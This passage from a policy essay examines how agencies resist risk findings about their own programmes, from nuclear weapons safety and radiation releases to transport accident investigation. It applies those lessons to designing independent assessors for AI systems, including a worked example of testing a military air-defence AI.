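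The rule is too flexible. It fits the planners' decision to leave out fire, which let them ask for more bombs, but it would also have fit a decision to count fire, since they could have wanted their weapons to look powerful. Friedman's version is narrower and easier to test. He expects agencies to promote threats that suit their existing way of working and to avoid those that "seem to require doctrinal innovation", even when a new mission might bring money. The Coast Guard, for example, might hesitate to warn about terrorism if that meant giving up harbour patrols. This version would also explain why a staff trained to calculate blast would avoid fire.

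The rule also fits individual offices better than whole agencies. The Defense Nuclear Agency existed to study what nuclear weapons do, so fire and smoke both gave it more to study, and it paid for research on both. The targeting staff, in the same department, used none of that research. If this is right, a government is most likely to take an alarming finding seriously when one of its offices has the job of studying that kind of harm.

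Friedman expects the CIA to be more accurate than the armed services' own analysts because accuracy is its job, although he thinks it still favours the services' views. Rivalry between agencies can also correct exaggeration. The Air Force, for example, may challenge an Army claim that would cost the Air Force money. The Navy tried to correct the first nuclear war plan in this way but failed.

### What larger studies have measured

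The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has done the best-known work on how agencies protect their reputations, mainly by studying the US Food and Drug Administration. One of his studies examined how drug approval times related to patients' groups and press coverage. He advises anyone trying to understand a regulator to "look at the audience, and look at the threats". Rimkutė quotes this line in *Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (2018) and applies the idea to scientific assessments.

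Rimkutė compared a French and a European food safety agency that had similar expertise and faced the same uncertain evidence on bisphenol A, a chemical in food packaging. In 2011 the French agency warned that it might harm unborn children. In 2015 the European agency found no risk at current exposure levels. In France, campaigners, ministers and parliament all wanted protection, and the French agency looked at whether the chemical could do harm without estimating how likely that was. The European agency faced critics who disagreed with one another, so it spent almost three years on an assessment it could defend against all of them. In 2023 it reversed that conclusion and found a health concern.

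Rimkutė relied on documents, 13 interviews and one public meeting, and did not test other explanations. If the theory holds for security agencies, it is discouraging, because the officials and congressional committees that pay for weapons usually want the programmes to continue. A defence agency's audience is therefore often more like the French audience than the European one, except that it is united in favour of going ahead.

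*Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence* (Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2013) analysed the Israeli banking regulator's responses to public comment from 1998 to 2009. The regulator tended to stay silent where its reputation was strong and to reply on core matters where its reputation was weaker. A later analysis, *Organizational reputation, the content of public allegations, and regulatory communication*, found that the regulator denied being too strict. When accused of leniency, it was more willing to admit problems, though it mostly blamed others for them. An agency's silence or vigorous reply is therefore poor evidence of whether the criticism is right.

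Surveys cover more people, but their questions are about wrongdoing in general, such as waste and fraud. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) found that fewer federal employees perceived wrongdoing in 2010 than in 1992. About a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Commends MSPB Study on Whistleblowing* (2011). These figures may not apply to a scientist whose study threatens a programme, because that scientist may never have seen anything illegal.

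*Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) draws on a survey sent to more than 63,000 federal scientists in 2018, but it analyses responses from health, environmental and natural resource agencies. No study of comparable size seems to have asked weapons scientists or intelligence analysts whether their superiors held back a finding, or checked such answers against what happened to the research.

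### Resistance that never came to light

The table has only six cases, but seven features that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways. The Atomic Energy Commission had most of the seven at once, so its record cannot show which of them mattered. The cases are also not independent, because three involve the Pentagon and the same weapons laboratories appear in more than one. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to see a feature as important in hindsight.

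A more serious problem is that most of these cases are famous because the resistance became public. Suppose 100 agencies resist a finding, and 50 of them control publication. If those 50 hide their resistance 80 percent of the time and the other 50 hide it 20 percent of the time, historians will know of 10 cases from the first group and 40 from the second. They might conclude that control over publication prevents resistance, when it only helped agencies hide it.

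Lawsuits distort the record by making sued agencies look worse than others, because courts can make an agency hand over its papers. Historians know so much about the Utah sheep deaths partly because the ranchers sued twice. An agency that was never sued may look better only because historians haven't read its files.

The radiation experiments are a rare case where we can estimate how much stayed hidden. In late 1993 GAO reported 13 secret, deliberate releases of radiation by the government. After the Defense and Energy departments searched their files, the number rose to several hundred. About 250 were near Pueblo Indian land in New Mexico, and the Los Angeles Times (1995) noted that full details did not come out until 1994. If the later count is right, outsiders had known of at most about 5 percent of the releases.

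Even that count depends on what officials wrote down and kept. ACHRE's *The Records of Our Past* acknowledges that the committee could not have told its story without government records, but that the story is still often fragmentary. ACHRE also found that officials had often failed to ensure that the records needed to judge later how a secret programme had affected people's health were created and kept.

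The cases are also mostly American, and the United States has freedom of information laws, powerful congressional committees and frequent lawsuits. The table includes no agencies from Britain, France, China or the Soviet Union, which also tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

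## Ways to protect risk assessment from the agency it judges

Much of the evidence in the older cases became public because a court, a congressional committee or a newspaper forced its release, often decades late. Insulation aims to bring such findings out sooner. It consists of legal, financial and organisational arrangements that stop the body responsible for a programme from controlling what anyone finds out about its risks. The United States has tried several of these arrangements, with mixed results.

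### Separating the judge from the programme

In October 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work between two new agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors. The other agency, which became part of the Energy Department three years later, took over nuclear research and weapons. As a result, the officials who judged reactors no longer worked for the people who wanted more reactors built.

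The regulator soon showed some independence. The old Commission had started a large study of reactor accidents, whose summary equated the danger from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites. In January 1979, after outside reviewers found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Congress had formally ended the dual mandate, but many of the old Commission's staff had moved to the new regulator.

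The split also did not cover weapons. The Energy Department built them, judged the safety of its own factories and paid for research on its workers' health. When a House panel investigated the factories in the 1980s, Representative Ron Wyden said that safety and production goals there "invariably come into conflict", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. In 1988 Congress created an outside board to advise on safety at these sites. The board could not give orders, but the energy secretary had to answer its recommendations in public. That seems to have helped in the 1990s, when the weapons laboratories and the department's offices had deadlocked over new rules for handling nuclear explosives. The board pressed for a resolution, and the department adopted new rules in 1996.

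Congress separated accident investigators more completely from the agencies they judge. Since 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board had been part of the Transportation Department, which also contained the aviation regulator, so an investigator might have to blame another agency in the same department for a crash. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner near Windsor, Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door. The regulator relied on a voluntary arrangement with the manufacturer to make the repairs. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. That December, Congress passed a law removing the board from the department, on the ground that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies.

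The National Transportation Safety Board cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. But the transport secretary must reply in writing to each one within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board reports that more than four-fifths of its recommendations lead to action, though some of those changes would have happened anyway. Its independence is also limited, because the law lets a president remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, without giving a reason at the time.

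### Moving the research but not the money

According to the National Academies, many people distrusted the Energy Department's studies of its own workers' health by the late 1980s, partly because the department treated the data as its property and did not release them. In 1989 the energy secretary, Admiral James Watkins, admitted to Congress that the research programme was short of staff and money and sat far down in the department's bureaucracy, according to GAO. Congress was already considering taking the research away from his department. Watkins appointed a panel of outside experts, which reported in March 1990 that an organisation could study itself only to a limited extent without a conflict of interest.

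The National Research Council's *SPEERA Executive Summary* (2006) reprints the panel's solution, which was to have the Department of Health and Human Services manage the studies that tested whether exposures caused disease, using its normal peer review and open competition for grants. The Energy Department would keep collecting the data and providing the money. The panel thought this could happen "without statutory changes", and the two departments signed an agreement within months.

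Some things improved. Health officials reviewed the studies they inherited and kept only 20. GAO's *Health and Safety* notes that the Energy Department began releasing the data from its past research to outside scientists in 1992. Critics therefore no longer had to take the department's conclusions on trust.

But the department under study still controlled the budget and produced the data. The National Research Council's *Program Management Assessment* (2006) recalls that one of its committees had predicted friction in 1990, warning that "trouble lies ahead". By 1994 the committee thought the agreement was delaying the completion and publication of research, according to *DOE Radiation Research Program is floundering*. (The Energy Department had requested that committee, which wanted the department's own scientists to keep doing some of the studies, so it was not a neutral judge of the transfer.)

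The arrangement then gradually lapsed. The health department's advisory committee stopped meeting in 2000, and its charter expired two years later. In April 2005 the energy secretary signed a renewal of the agreement, but the health department asked for changes to the text and had still not signed more than a year later. The health department was supposed to be the independent agency, yet it let the arrangement lapse, which would have been harder to do if a statute had required it.

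### A tester inside the Pentagon

In 1983 Congress created the operational test office as a critic within the defence department, despite the Pentagon's objections. By law its director reports to the secretary "without intervening review or approval", may see any test data in the department, and sends an annual report to the secretary and Congress at the same time. The president must tell Congress the reasons for dismissing a director.

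The office had an early success in August 1985, when Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent about 1.8 billion dollars, after the office watched it perform badly in realistic tests. But the Pentagon had taken until that year to fill the director's job. Congress had also protected the director's right to speak better than the director's ability to investigate. The law requires "sufficient" staff without giving a number, which left room for the cut of 2025.

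### The Drell panel on nuclear weapons safety

In 1990 Congress asked three physicists whether an American nuclear weapon could explode by accident. Unlike the bodies described above, they had to judge a danger that was both secret and possibly catastrophic.

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, and a single switch in the "safe" position kept it from exploding, according to declassified reports published by the National Security Archive (2022). Two more bomber crashes scattered plutonium over Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. In 1968 the Pentagon required that a warhead have less than a one-in-a-million chance of going off in a fire or crash.

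By 1972 Sandia, the national laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, had found a way to meet this limit. Its engineers enclosed the firing circuit in a barrier against stray electricity and left only one path through it, past two switches called strong links. One closes only when a person enters the right code, and the other only when the weapon follows the right flight path. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) gives each strong link less than one chance in a thousand of failing in an accident. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million, which meets the limit. A hot enough fire might defeat both at once, so the engineers added a weak link, a part the weapon needs in order to explode and that breaks at a lower temperature than the strong links.

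New weapons could be built with these parts, but many older ones in service lacked them, including some loaded on bombers that stood ready to take off. Sandia's own managers were the first to resist a refit. In February 1974 Robert Peurifoy, who directed weapon development there, had a proposal for one presented to them. Two vice presidents objected that it would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that newer weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money should go to research. That November Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the government anyway, recommending that it refit or retire seven types of weapon.

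William Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, recalled in a history quoted by the National Security Archive that the response was "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's staff showed visitors circuit boards that fires and crashes had damaged. Some senior officials were furious. By 1990 about 5,000 people had seen the display, but bombers on alert still carried the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile without the new parts.

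Officials had some honest reasons for going slowly. Refits cost money, and many of the old weapons were due to retire. No American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder called this record "perfect" in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*. But the Pentagon counts about 30 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 2 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, which is 20,000 times the limit, there would still have been about a 55 percent chance that none of them caused one.

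The other reasons concerned who reviewed the weapons. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the full version of the panel's report, an officer from the service that used a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed it, and most members reported to that service. The Energy Department was supposed to provide a check, but its top weapons post had no permanent holder for more than three years. Reviewers in 1985 and 1988 had complained about neglected safety problems, with limited effect.

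Luck played a large part in what happened next. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague. Peurifoy briefed him, and Glenn took the matter to Watkins. The Pentagon and the Energy Department began a study of the missile, and a Pentagon official demanded that it include numerical probabilities. The Energy Department had long argued that nobody could predict so precisely how burning hardware would behave. The department's member of the regular safety group had already filed a minority opinion that the missile failed the standard, and in July 1990 the numerical study reached the same conclusion. By then the laboratories' directors had testified to Congress, the Washington Post had reported the dispute, and Defence Secretary Dick Cheney had taken the missile off alert.

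Cheney ordered the missile off the bombers in June 1990, the same month the House committee appointed the Drell panel, so the panel was not responsible for its removal. The members were Sidney Drell of Stanford, the Nobel laureate Charles Townes, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. Watkins promised full cooperation, and the three men saw the secret designs. Their access mattered because new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than their designers had believed, which outsiders without clearances could not have known.

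The panel published most of its report that December and put the details of individual weapons in a secret section. The public learned that only 52 percent of the stockpile had the new electrical safety system, and only a quarter had an explosive that is hard to set off by accident. The panel wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that officials could no longer be satisfied with a "lack of evidence that it is unsafe". It proposed "red teams" separate from the designers to look for flaws. These teams could take an unresolved dispute directly to the two cabinet secretaries.

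Cheney and Watkins issued a joint safety policy in 1991, as the panel had asked. By the mid-1990s the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, considered the panel's concerns "mostly resolved" in its paper *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. Much of this was because the Cold War had ended, which let the government retire old weapons it might otherwise have kept.

The panel had less effect on a weapon the military still wanted. The Navy's new Trident II missile carried its warheads in a ring around a rocket motor that could detonate, and the warheads contained the more sensitive explosive. Changing the explosive would have meant giving up about 10 percent of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads, or some explosive power. The panel asked for an immediate review, but the Navy kept the design, and those warheads still contain that explosive. Congress at least knew what the Navy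 was choosing, and the choice may be defensible because crews load the missiles in isolated places.

### Terms for an AI assessor

The table takes eight terms from these cases and matches each to a feature that went with resistance.

| Term | What it counters | Precedent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders help choose the head, who serves a fixed term | An agency judging its own programme | GAO's head, who serves 15 years | A president may try to dismiss the head anyway |
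| Several years' funding that bypasses the agency | Control over money | The 1990 health transfer, which lacked it | Congress can still cut it |
| A right to publish, with narrow redactions that an outsider can review | Control over publication, fear of lawsuits | The Drell panel's public report | The secret part may hold the main point |
| Legal access to models, logs and test data | Control over data | The test office's right to see records | Staff may write less down |
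| Cleared outside reviewers | Secrecy, missing expertise | The Drell panel | Few people qualify |
| Recorded dissent | Private views that differ from public ones | The minority opinion on the SRAM-A | Superiors can identify the dissenter |
| A written reply by a deadline | Uncertainty that nobody studies | The transport secretary's 90 days | A polite refusal satisfies it |
| A second assessor abroad | Pressure from political leaders, few rival experts | Britain's tests of American models | Allies share secrets and interests |

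A record of dissent would have helped the Utah ranchers in 1956, when the government answered that nobody "now" disagreed with its report on their sheep. The head of GAO is a useful model because only Congress can remove that official. But under a 1986 Supreme Court ruling, an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. An AI assessor with the same protection could investigate and publish but could not stop a system from entering service.

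Several recent laws and bills contain one or two of these terms. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and appoint independent experts to do the testing. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, lets companies black out parts of their safety documents for reasons such as trade secrets or national security. They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the full text for five years. This is a good model for an agency, because a reader who knows that a paragraph is missing, and roughly why, can ask a court or a committee to look at it.

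The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further on access. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them for government testing or face fines of at least $1 million a day. But it would put the testing programme in the Energy Department, which builds nuclear weapons and promotes AI for science, and would give the assessors little protection from that department.

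These laws do the least for military AI. The European law exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and the Californian one regulates companies. The American defence act for fiscal 2026 does order the Pentagon to create a team to assess the AI models it uses. But the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer would lead that team, so the office that promotes AI in the armed forces would also assess it.

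### The international panels

Two international bodies now review the science of AI risk. One, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the report states that its writers had "full discretion over its content". Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so one government pays for much of the work.

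The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members from a list proposed by the secretary-general, for three-year terms starting in February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The fixed term helps protect the panel's assessments. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) says that members serve "in their personal capacities" and that the panel is responsible for what it publishes. Its findings are to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

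*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) finds the panel's protections too weak. The panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. It states that "no member endorses every point" but doesn't show who disagreed about what. The critics want published minority views, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding that no single donor can steer. They say they have no evidence of capture, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the body that first recommended the panel.

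Some of these gaps go back to the founding resolution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules and left the panel's procedures open. Sources also disagree about where the secretariat sits. Tucker and colleagues place it in the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policies to promote, while the Council says governments deliberately kept it out of that office.

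Governments have also treated the panel's independence as a political question. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine objected to a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel* quotes the American representative calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

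Both bodies mainly review existing research, and neither has a right to see secret test results. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI. The two bodies can establish what scientists know about AI in general, which makes it harder for an agency to dismiss a risk as fantasy, but they could not discover that a particular weapon is unsafe.

### The costs of independence

An assessor that publishes bad news may lose the cooperation it depends on. This risk is serious where access is voluntary, because a company can stop sharing its models. Even a law that compels a company to hand over a model can't make its engineers explain what worries them. Transport investigators address this problem by letting manufacturers' engineers help establish the facts of a crash while keeping them out of the analysis.

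Outsiders may also know too little. None of the first five members of the board that oversees nuclear weapons plants seems to have worked on weapon design, and Sandia veterans suspected them of applying rules for power reactors to bombs. Appointing people like Foster, who had run a weapons laboratory, would add expertise, but such people have friends and reputations in the field they are judging. Most AI experts have worked for AI companies, own shares in them or hope to be hired by them. Others belong to groups that campaign against the technology. Disclosing these ties helps readers allow for possible bias, and a panel with both kinds of expert is harder to dismiss.

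Every additional person with access adds some risk of a leak. If each reviewer has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 3 percent for three reviewers and about 40 percent for fifty. This is a reason to keep review panels small, but not to do without them. Leaks can also happen when official channels fail, as in the SRAM-A dispute, when people inside the system took the story to a newspaper.

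Agencies can also easily ignore independent advice without suppressing it. In 1989, after one of the earlier reviews, the Pentagon and the Energy Department set up a joint committee on weapons safety. Both gradually sent more junior people to its meetings, and in 1994 it was merged into another committee. A duty to reply in writing makes advice harder to ignore, but officials can meet it with a polite reply that doesn't address the recommendations. Assessors therefore need some way to follow up, such as an annual list of unanswered recommendations that goes to the people who approve the budget.

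### One finding under two designs

Suppose the armed forces buy an AI system that watches the sky around air bases and recommends which objects to shoot down. A tester simulates 2,400 approaches by light civilian aircraft while an enemy jams the base's radio. The system labels six of them as attack drones, or one in 400. The forces expect about 600 such approaches a year, and human operators catch nine mistakes in ten. The expected number of wrongful attacks each year is

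$$600 \times \frac{1}{400} \times \frac{1}{10} = 0.15$$

or one about every seven years.

Under a weak design, the tester works for the officer in charge of the programme, and the company has lent its software on condition that nobody publishes the results. The officer correctly objects that the simulator is crude and asks for a better one, but the budget has no money for it. The defence secretary receives a summary that accurately says the system was right in more than 99 percent of cases, while the six errors go into a secret appendix. The tester's contract ends in September. Although nobody has lied, the system enters service in the spring without anyone having checked the simulator.

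In a strong design, the tester works for an office with its own budget and a head who serves a six-year term. The office has a legal right to the software and its logs. It sends its report to the secretary and the armed services committees on the same day. The secretary has 60 days to answer, and gives the same answer as before, that the simulator is crude.

This time three cleared outsiders investigate the objection and find it partly right. Four of the six errors came from a fault in how the simulator draws propellers. That leaves two errors in 2,400 runs, or one in 1,200, and lowers the expected rate to one wrongful attack every 20 years. One reviewer dissents in writing, arguing that the lower figure might be luck, because 2,400 runs would produce two or fewer errors about 6 percent of the time even if the true rate were still one in 400. She withdraws her objection after a British laboratory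 that tests the same system runs another 10,000 approaches on its own simulator and counts nine errors, or about one in 1,100. The public version of the report leaves out how the jamming works, with a note marking the omission.

All this takes perhaps five months longer, and real drones might attack in the meantime. The secretary could allow the system into service immediately, on condition that a second operator confirms every target while the radio is jammed. The secretary could also reject the findings and impose no condition, but would give the reasons in writing, and the committees would have them before voting on the next year's budget.
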